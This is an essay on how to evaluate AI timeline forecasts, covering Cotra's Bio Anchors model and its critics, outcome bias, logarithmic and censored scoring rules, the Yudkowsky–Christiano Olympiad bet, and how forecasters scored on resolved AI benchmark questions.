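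In 2026 a critic found it suspicious that Cotra's views had moved in the same direction as the opinion around her, while she attributed the change mainly to thinking. This is a fair suspicion to raise, because it rests on what she wrote in 2022. But people who consider the same good argument should tend to change their views in the same direction, so the agreement proves little by itself.

### The rate of algorithmic progress

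Cotra's reasons in 2022 did not include algorithms improving faster than she had assumed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that underestimating this improvement was the model's main error. He uses a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. She had ignored that training runs would get longer, which matters less. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the figure turned out to be about 200%.

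| Rate | Time to double | Gain in one year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 30 months | about 30% | 4 times |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | about 70% | about 13 times |
| Crox's figure for leading AI | about 8 months | 200% | about 240 times |

Errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose developers need a trillion times more effective computation than they have, and the physical computation they use grows 3.6-fold each year. With algorithms improving by 30% a year they would get there in about 18 years, and with algorithms improving by 200% a year in about 12. (Cotra's own model is more complicated, because spending slows down in later decades.)

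The middle row of the table comes from Cotra's main source, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The most recent needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Cotra also used a second-hand summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing, in which the computation required had halved every 13 to 36 months.

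Cotra then chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system, which might also need improvements in several separate abilities. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" here, and that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any of the other three main parts.

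### Whether the error was visible in 2020

Cotra assumed 0.4 doublings per year, the image classifiers gave 0.75, and the later figure is about 1.6. Her decision to go slower than her main source accounts for about 30% of the gap between her assumption and the later figure, and anyone reading the report in 2020 could have seen that decision and rejected it. Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster gains for some transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, and for some systems that learn by trial and error. A critic in 2020 could have argued that transformers were a better guide than image classifiers.

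The other 70% of the gap was harder to see. Alexander says that later research found measured progress to vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found the simplest improvements. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, the same technique improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOPs and fourfold at 10^25. A test on small image classifiers could easily miss most of the benefit. The 200% figure also depends on how researchers measure progress, so it is less certain than it looks.

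Cotra had respectable reasons for choosing a slow rate of algorithmic progress, and the later data doesn't make them foolish. The better criticism is that she put too little effort into estimating the rate. It compounds over every year of the forecast, she knew she had barely studied it, and she was writing a 169-page report for a foundation with a great deal of money to give away. More research would have been worthwhile even if it had only led her to a wider range of rates, which would have added probability to early dates, perhaps without moving the median much.

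By 2022 the case for a faster doubling rate was stronger. A reader of Cotra's update asked whether she still assumed that doubling took two and a half years, since he had heard from Jaime Sevilla and others that newer data suggested it took one year. So her revised forecast moved closer to today's prevailing view without correcting the error that Alexander considers most important.

Alexander also judges Cotra's forecast against other forecasts, not against an outcome. He calls it about twenty years too late because most people in the field now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The data on algorithms shows that one of her inputs was wrong, but nobody yet knows how far off her date was.

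### The critique of 2021

Yudkowsky criticized the model long before the new data on algorithms arrived. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with Hans Moravec, who had forecast humanlike AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky objects that the brain's use of computation is of very little help in predicting when people will build AGI, because the computation AGI needs depends on methods that nobody has discovered yet. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late, based on his own view of AI.

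These two claims need different evidence. If the method was uninformative, its dates could have been wrong in either direction, so fast progress since 2021 mainly supports the second claim. The first has to be judged on the argument, which used facts available before 2020. The critique came after Cotra's report, but she could have read it by the time of her update.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions the report didn't make. Karnofsky treats the model as a way of setting bounds. If developers could eventually build transformative AI by training an enormous network with known methods, they might find a cheaper way sooner, but they probably wouldn't need much longer. This defence raises a difficulty that was already visible in 2021. If the model tends to give late dates, a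 forecaster's best guess should be earlier than the model's, yet Cotra's personal median was about the same. She said other ways of thinking about timelines hadn't moved her far from it. She also allowed a 20% chance that scaling known methods wouldn't work, which is a reason for later dates.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to Alexander's review, criticizes the method and also gives a verdict based on results. The criticism of the method concerns rough estimates made by multiplying several guesses. If five independent guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. Multiplying guesses works for estimating the number of car dealerships in a country, because most people can guess each quantity fairly well, but it fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality. The post's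 example is the evolutionary anchor, over 90% of which is computation by nematode worms.

Critics could have raised that objection in 2020, but it doesn't explain the forecast's late date. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that removing them barely changes the forecast. The critic answers that a process that could produce such an anchor can't be trusted to produce the others. That is a reason to check the other anchors carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

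The post then says, "The proof of a forecast is in whether it was correct." It declares Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right, although transformative AI has not arrived and even scoring their forecasts against each other would require an arrival date. A comment below the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, says that both "stepwise validity and final accuracy" are worth prizing. A critic could have checked stepwise validity in 2020, but final accuracy can't be checked yet.

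### The dispute of December 2025

In December 2025 Yudkowsky publicly asked whether Open Philanthropy's beliefs had misdirected its money. He thought the foundation had relied on a median AI timeline of more than 30 years and a risk of AI catastrophe below 10%, and that both beliefs were visibly unjustified at the time. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. The replies mixed evidence from the time with judgments about how AI had developed since.

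| Argument | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecasts based on the brain had failed | Yudkowsky | Evidence of the time |
| Staff told him that Cotra's view was representative and would guide grants | Yudkowsky | Testimony about the time |
| His 2021 critique is clearly correct in retrospect | Yudkowsky | Progress since |
| Cotra gave early dates a real chance | Defenders | Evidence of the time |
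| Even senior OpenAI researchers were unsure that their methods would scale | Defenders | Testimony about the time |
| Many staff had shorter timelines, and most AI safety funding was aimed at such scenarios | Defenders | Testimony about the time |
| Cotra foresaw the growth in spending better than superforecasters did | Defenders | Progress since |
| Yudkowsky's own dates may turn out too early | Defenders | An outcome nobody knows yet |

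Yudkowsky doesn't accept the width of the distribution as a defence. He compares it to an expert on a sinking ship telling passengers that there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week. The analogy assumes that the ship is already sinking, which is the point in dispute. In 2020, a 10% chance by 2031 was a serious warning by most people's standards. Whether it was serious enough depends on the evidence available at the time, which the analogy doesn't include.

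Yudkowsky has a better argument about the model's flexibility. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, its users don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He may be right, and a model is useful if two people can use it to find exactly where they disagree. But anyone could have tested the range of results in 2020, and that range was a good reason not to treat 2050 as an independent finding.

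The comparison with superforecasters contains evidence from the time as well as evidence from the outcome. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and even the most expensive of 2050 to cost only $300 million. Cotra's model had put a billion-dollar run in 2025. She came closer, but that is evidence from the outcome and bears on her accuracy. The much lower forecasts from careful outsiders are evidence from 2022, and they count against the idea that Cotra had simply given her employer a comfortable answer. They don't show that her own estimate of AGI was sound, since she could have been somewhat too cautious and the superforecasters much too cautious.

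Yudkowsky also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for changing its views. He says the prizes went to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, and that anyone who understood the organisation could have predicted this. That prediction is good evidence about the foundation if he wrote it down beforehand, but weaker evidence without a dated record, because of hindsight bias. He added that events had gone against the essays' conclusions, but this doesn't show whether the judges had good reasons when they awarded the prizes.

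The defenders' claims about dissent have some documentary support. Tom Davidson, who worked with Open Philanthropy, produced a revised model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Although the foundation published it two months after ChatGPT appeared, an engineer on the project says the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also denied that his colleagues there had shared Cotra's long timelines.

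None of this fully answers Yudkowsky, who asked about power over money and had said in advance that tolerance of dissent wouldn't impress him. One defender had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety funding went to work aimed at shorter timelines or higher risks, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. If so, Cotra's median had much less influence on grants than Yudkowsky supposes. A researcher could check the defender's claim by going through the dates, amounts and stated purposes of grants made before November 2022.

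## How much an arrival date shows about a forecaster

Judging forecasters only by the evidence of their time ignores their results, which should count for something. If AGI arrives in 2029, people who gave it a good chance of arriving by then will deserve some credit over people who didn't. They will probably deserve less than they expect, and a judge can calculate how much if both sides stated probabilities.

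### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey, whose experiments demonstrated outcome bias, also explain when a result is fair evidence about a decision. They divide information into three classes. Only the person making the decision has "actor information", only the person judging it has "judge information", and both have "joint information". The result is judge information, since nobody can use it to make the decision. It can't make the decision better or worse, but it can help the judge guess what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey consider it reasonable for a judge who has no information except the result to start by assuming that a disaster came from a bad decision.

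How much an outcome reveals about a forecaster depends on how much of her evidence she kept private. Suppose a forecaster at a leading AI company gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and says she has seen unpublished results that she can't describe. A judge thinks there is a 50% chance that these results justify her forecast and a 50% chance that they are worthless, in which case his own estimate of 20% is right. Arrival by 2030 is three times as likely if her results are good, so it would raise his confidence in them from 50% to 75%. If AGI didn't arrive by 2030, his confidence would fall to 33%.

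The other forecaster has published his whole argument. The judge has studied it, which is a better way to assess it than checking the arrival date, and is 95% sure that it supports only 20%. An arrival by 2030 would again favour 60% over 20% by three to one, but it would raise the judge's probability that the argument supported 60% only from 5% to about 14%.

Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when people have a motive to mislead their judges about what they know. A founder raising money for an AI company has such a motive, and so does an employee whose shares depend on public excitement. Baron and Hershey still suspect that when results deserve some weight, people give them too much.

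Researchers have disagreed about whether judging by results is a bias. In a study by Lipshitz, *Either a medal or a corporal*, Israeli army officers assessed a commander who either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do something more appropriate, and who either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the commander's decision more justified when he succeeded. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, objected that research on such judgments had not shown them to be biased. An officer might, for instance, take success as a sign that the commander knew something about the enemy that the description left out.

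Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that bad decisions lead to failure, this decision led to failure, and so this decision was bad. That reasoning is invalid as a proof, but it can be sound as an argument about probabilities. Suppose good decisions succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 60%. If half of all decisions are good, a failure lowers the chance that this one was good from 50% to 33%. If 90% are good, a failure lowers it only to 82%. So a failure is evidence of a bad decision, and Lipshitz's charge applies only to people who treat it as more than that, usually because they forget how common good decisions are.

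Baron and Hershey hold that a judge who knows everything the decision-maker knew should ignore the result. Bronfman disagrees in *Rationality in Hindsight*, where he imagines a basketball star choosing between Cleveland and Miami. You have read all the reports and concluded that they favour Cleveland, but the player then picks Miami. Bronfman argues that the choice is some evidence that the reports didn't favour Cleveland, even though you knew what was in them.

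His argument starts from how people treat experts. If you learned that a better reasoner with the same evidence as you expected the star to choose Cleveland, you would become more confident of Cleveland. Perfect reasoning deserves at least as much deference as an expert's, so you should also become more confident of Cleveland if you assume that the evidence really supports it. The hypothesis that the evidence supported Cleveland therefore predicts that the star will go there, and the star's move to Miami counts against it, as a failed prediction would count against any other hypothesis.

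Bronfman considers the objection that it is unfair to criticise a person using facts she could not have known. This objection would succeed if the judge were blaming her for not knowing the result, but he is only using the result as a clue to what her evidence supported, since he may have misread that evidence. A second objection is that good reasoning about flowers should consider only facts about flowers, not facts about which conclusions are rational. Bronfman answers with the example of a drug that usually makes people reason absurdly about flowers without noticing. Someone who learns that she took it should lose confidence in her conclusions, even if it happened not to affect her.

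The disagreement with Baron and Hershey is smaller than it looks. In their gamble, a roulette wheel gave an 80% chance of winning, so it was already clear what the evidence supported, and nobody could learn more about that from the result. Nobody is that certain about what the AI research of 2023 supported. If Bronfman is right, as he seems to be, even a judge who has read all of a forecaster's notes may change his mind a little about the forecaster when AGI arrives. He should change it less the more thoroughly he had already worked out what the notes supported.

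### From a result to a score

To work out how much credit a forecaster has earned, a judge needs a scoring rule, which gives the forecaster a penalty based on her probabilities and what happened. A scoring rule is proper if she expects her best score when she reports what she believes. The best-known proper rule is the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is one bit if she gave the actual result 50%, two bits if she gave it 25%, and zero if she gave it 100%.

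If a forecaster believes that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2036, reporting 40% gives her an expected loss of 0.97 bits under the logarithmic score. Reporting 10% raises that to 1.42 bits, and reporting 70% raises it to 1.25. Her expected loss is lowest when she reports the probability she believes. If a magazine instead gave her points equal to the probability she put on the actual result, she would expect 0.52 points for reporting 40% but 0.60 for reporting 0%, so she would have an incentive to report a more extreme probability than she believes.

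Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show how an improper scoring rule can rank the wrong forecaster first. They simulate five forecasters predicting when 10,000 factory products will fail. Each product's lifetime is the sum of three random periods, and the forecasters know different amounts about those periods. Lower scores are better.

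| Forecaster | Knowledge and reasoning | Logarithmic score | Linear score (improper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Knows only the overall pattern, reasons perfectly | 2.28 | −0.12 |
| Muli | Knows one period, reasons perfectly | 1.86 | −0.19 |
| Hannah | Knows two periods, reasons perfectly | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Penny | Knows what Hannah knows, expects failure too soon | 1.29 | −0.67 |
| Omar | Knows what Hannah knows, expects failure too late | 1.43 | −0.25 |

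The linear rule, which is much like the magazine's, puts Penny ahead of Hannah even though Penny has the same information and misuses it. The logarithmic score correctly puts Hannah first. But Lucy, Muli and Hannah all reason perfectly, yet their logarithmic scores are far apart because they know different things. Penny and Omar even beat Lucy, who makes no mistakes. So even a good score over 10,000 cases doesn't show that a forecaster reasoned well.

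The logarithmic score suits comparisons between forecasters because the difference between two penalties is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the December 2025 argument about Cotra's model, one of her defenders guessed that in 2020 she would have given about a 10% chance to AGI arriving between 2025 and 2036, and that people with much shorter timelines might have given 40%. If AGI arrives in that period, the 40% forecast will have given the result four times the probability that Cotra's did, and so will lead by 2 bits. If it doesn't, Cotra's forecast will have given 90% to what happened and the other 60%, a ratio of 1.5, so she would lead by about 0.6 bits.

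Two bits is useful but not overwhelming evidence. A judge who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the 40% forecast by four to one. One who had read both sides' reasons and favoured Cotra's forecast by nine to one should still favour it, by nine to four. As the defender pointed out, people's disagreements look more extreme when they compare medians than probabilities for the same period. He also thought that some people with short timelines had put a lot of probability on AGI arriving before now. Anyone who gave that a 20% chance has already lost about 0.3 bits.

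### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad is a rare case in which two people prominent in the timelines debate gave different probabilities for the same event and the outcome later became known. Neither expected an AI to win gold. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests could win gold at it. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

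In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the human contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. The terms of the bet caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle both the market and the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market eventually resolved to yes, with his agreement.

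Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky gained one bit when it happened. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that result 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. This asymmetry is fair, since both had expected no AI to win. Christiano calculated both figures in 2022, before the outcome was known.

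Christiano at first wrote that an observer who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much if an AI won gold. A reader called this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05, partly because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, whereas observers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He also thought the question had little bearing on their deeper disagreements, such as whether progress would be continuous in crowded fields.

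The doubling is still correct for the narrow question of whether 8% or 16% was the better forecast. An observer makes a mistake by applying the full doubling to a much broader question, such as which man to trust about when AGI will arrive. If AGI arrives in 2030, people will probably make the same mistake on a larger scale and treat an accurate date as proof of everything else the forecaster believed about AI.

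Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecast for AI itself. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That doubles the odds, so the medal was one bit of evidence about the future of AI, which would be easy to confuse with the one bit it provided about Yudkowsky.

In the comments under Christiano's post, another reader put the chance of gold at 30%. His forecast scored almost two bits better than Christiano's and nearly one bit better than Yudkowsky's, though he gave the least argument of the three. When asked for his reasoning, he said it was "just an intuition" that the problem would be easier than most people thought.

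### Scoring forecasts before AGI arrives

Statisticians call an event right-censored if it has not happened by the time of scoring, so they know only that its date is later. Leaving such events out brings back the forecaster's dilemma. When Taggart and colleagues counted only the roughly 21% of factory products that failed within four months, Penny, who always expects failure too soon, scored better than Hannah.

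The censored logarithmic score avoids this. If the event has happened, the forecaster's penalty depends on the probability she gave to its date, as before. If it hasn't, her penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the event taking at least this long. Taggart and colleagues found that this rule puts Hannah first again when forecasts are scored at six months.

The rule puts a number on what people loosely call failed forecasts, and the penalties are small. Shane Legg gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2018. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts this as a failure, but he lost only 0.15 bits. Scott Alexander will lose about 0.4 bits if 2027 ends without AGI.

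Suppose three people forecast in January 2022 when AGI would arrive. An engineer's median was five years away, an economist's 15 and a physicist's 30. Each thought the hazard was constant, meaning that AGI had the same chance of arriving in any year that began without it.

| Forecaster | Yearly chance of arrival | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 | Penalty if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 12.9% | 50% | 1 bit |
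| Economist | 4.5% | 79% | 1/3 of a bit |
| Physicist | 2.3% | 89% | 1/6 of a bit |

With a constant hazard, a forecast loses one bit for each period without AGI equal to its median. Five years is the engineer's full median, a third of the economist's and a sixth of the physicist's. If 2026 ends without AGI, the physicist will lead the engineer by five-sixths of a bit. A judge who began by trusting them equally should then favour the physicist's forecast by about 64% to 36%.

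The penalties above are based only on the fact that AGI has not arrived. AI has also improved quickly since 2022, and many people would say that this counts in the engineer's favor. They may be right, but only if she predicted the rapid progress more confidently than the physicist did. He may have expected the same progress and thought that it would still leave most of the work toward AGI undone.

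The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is another proper way to score a forecast before AGI arrives. For every moment up to the scoring date, the judge compares the probability the forecaster gave to AGI having arrived by then with 1 if it had arrived or 0 if it hadn't. The judge squares the differences and adds them up over time to get a penalty in years. If 2026 ends without AGI, the engineer's penalty is 0.49 years, the economist's 0.08 and the physicist's 0.02.

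Both scores produce the same ranking here, but they treat near misses differently. Suppose a forecaster was sure that AGI would arrive in 2033, and it arrives in January 2034. Her logarithmic penalty is infinite because she gave the actual date no chance. Her CRPS penalty is at most about a year. A judge who thinks a small error in the date should add only a small penalty will prefer the CRPS, though he can't read its penalties as likelihood ratios.

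People who give only a single date are harder to score. Taggart and colleagues prove that before the event a judge can fairly score a median, or a range whose ends are percentiles, but not a mean, because a mean depends on probabilities beyond the scoring date. Suppose two forecasters each give AGI a 90% chance of arriving in exactly one year. One puts the remaining 10% on arrival in 20 years, and the other puts it on arrival in 60. Their means are 2.9 years and 6.9 years, but a judge who scores them after ten years can't distinguish the means because the two forecasts are identical until then. He can still score their medians, which are both one year.

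Another problem with a mean is that it becomes infinite if a forecaster gives any chance to AGI never arriving. The median remains a date as long as she gives "never" less than a 50% chance. The 2028 in Legg's 2009 post was a mean, so while AGI has not arrived, a judge should score his 90% range rather than the mean.

Medians have their own weakness, which is that they can leave forecasters tied for years. The penalty is the distance between the median and the arrival date, with any date later than the scoring date counted as the scoring date. If 2026 ends without AGI, the engineer, the economist and the physicist will all have a penalty of zero, because none of their medians falls before then, and only their full distributions will separate them. The historian whose median was 2060 and the actuary whose median was 2036 would also be tied on their medians until 2036, unless AGI arrived first.

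Taggart and colleagues assume a scoring date that is fixed in advance, and the choice of date can change how imperfect forecasters rank. On the CRPS, Omar beats Muli with a scoring date of six months but loses to him with one of twelve. Someone who scored AI forecasters on whichever day a rival looked worst would be misusing a sound method. A proper score also guarantees only that good forecasts do better on average. The Bureau of Meteorology can compare flood forecasts issued at 665 different times, whereas AGI will arrive at most once.

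### How large the lead would be

Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2031, nine years after the three forecasts. The engineer had thought arrival six times as likely as the physicist did at any moment, provided it hadn't happened yet. That factor of six gives her a lead of 2.6 bits. But each year without AGI had lowered her score by a fifth of a bit and his by a thirtieth, so she had lost a sixth of a bit a year relative to him, or 1.5 bits over the nine years. She finishes about 1.1 bits ahead.

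| AGI arrives at the start of | Engineer's lead over the physicist | Economist's lead over the physicist |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.8 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 2031 | 1.1 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 2040 | −0.4 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 2052 | −2.4 bits | 0 |

Evidence of 1.1 bits only about doubles the odds in the engineer's favour. A judge who had studied both forecasters' reasons in 2022, and favoured the physicist's forecast by four to one, should still favour it by nearly two to one, even though by 2031 newspapers might well describe the engineer as a visionary and the physicist as someone who missed the most important event of his lifetime. An arrival could give the engineer a lead of at most 2.6 bits over the physicist, and only if AGI had arrived immediately.

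Medians are also a poor guide to which forecaster will score better. The engineer's median was the end of 2026 and the economist's was the end of 2036, so any arrival after the end of 2031 would be closer to the economist's median. But the engineer would score better for any arrival before late 2033, because she gave each year until then more probability than the economist did.

Disputes about what counts as AGI can change a forecaster's lead by more than the size of the lead. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought that AGI already existed. If it arrived at the start of that month, the engineer leads the physicist by 1.8 bits. If it had not arrived by then, the physicist leads the engineer by 0.8 bits. The definition accounts for the whole 2.6-bit difference, since everyone is looking at the same AI systems.

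People who agree that AGI comes in stages could still disagree about the score. Each year of delay lowers the engineer's score by a sixth of a bit relative to the physicist's, so with Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI, the choice of stage could shift their relative scores by up to one bit. A judge should score each forecaster by the definition she wrote down. If the engineer was forecasting minimal AGI and the physicist full AGI, the judge can't compare them in bits, because they gave probabilities for different events.

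The constant hazard is an assumption too, and not a very realistic one, because most forecasters think AGI is more likely in some years than in others. Suppose the engineer had instead spread her probability evenly over ten years and the physicist had spread his evenly over 60. Their medians would still be five and 30 years away. If AGI arrived at the start of 2031, she would lead by 2.6 bits instead of 1.1. But if it arrived in 2032 or later, she would have given it no chance, and her logarithmic penalty would be infinite.

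Most people who have argued about AI timelines have published at most a median, so anyone who scores them in bits has to assume the rest of the distribution. The scorer could easily choose, without meaning to, a shape that favors a forecaster they admire. It would be fairer to try several plausible shapes and report the range of leads they produce. Even the two shapes used here give a range of 1.1 to 2.6 bits for an arrival in 2031.

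## What resolved short-term forecasts add

Even if everyone agreed on when AGI arrived, that date would usually provide only one or two bits of evidence favouring one serious forecaster over another. But forecasters have also made hundreds of predictions about test scores, spending and revenue, and many of these can already be scored. The results can show that a forecaster's method tends to underestimate or overestimate the pace of change, but they reveal much less about whose AGI date to believe.

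### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 participants predicted what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
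| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Timing made the MATH forecast look especially bad. The previous best score was about 7%, and researchers published the 50.3% score on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters expected only 21% by June 2023, so their forecast for that date would still have been too low.

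The contestants may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was only about $20 a question, but their error is weaker evidence of carelessness because well-paid specialists also seem to have predicted far too little progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

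Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year running.

Steinhardt criticised that MMLU forecast before the result was known, pointing out that its median was 72.5% when combining two published techniques should already give 74.2%. His criticism would have been just as sound if progress had then stalled. Hypermind's forecasters may have an excuse, since one participant recalled that the site limited how wide a forecast could be.

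He also graded his reasoning separately from his accuracy. He had listed in advance the improvements he expected to raise the MATH score, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that newer models would learn from more data as well as being larger. He called his reasoning "good but not great", a lower mark than his percentiles alone would suggest.

### The 2022 tournament

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. The participants debated in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Forecasting ended on 31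 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. On four AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
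| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The 2.3% may slightly understate the superforecasters' forecast for a gold medal by the end of 2025, because the tournament's full report reportedly gives 2025 as their 5th-percentile year, which implies about 5%. Both figures are still low, and below the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

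Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

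Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Alexander's rock would have done well on those questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's forecasts, but even the median didn't clearly beat the rule that continued the trend.

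An earlier tournament gives further reason not to assume that forecasters always underestimate AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto questions whether all of these measures matter. The computing questions, for instance, relied partly on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

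### Forecasts for 2025

A group that expected fast progress did better at forecasting benchmarks. The AI Digest asked 421 people to make forecasts about AI for 2025, recruiting most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results and checked how often the 80% intervals some respondents gave contained the true figure.

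| Question | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
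| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, nearly matched two results, and were too low on the rest. Their worst forecast was for revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

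The FrontierMath forecast was less steady than its median suggests. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. People who updated on the news moved in the right direction but slightly too far.

### LEAP and Benjamin Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he scored its forecasts and his own, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while experts had underestimated it somewhat less.

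Todd's figures mostly hold up against the other records, though some of the misses are smaller or less certain than he suggests.

| Measure | Panel's forecast for 2026 | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Result according to Todd | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | – | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | 33% |
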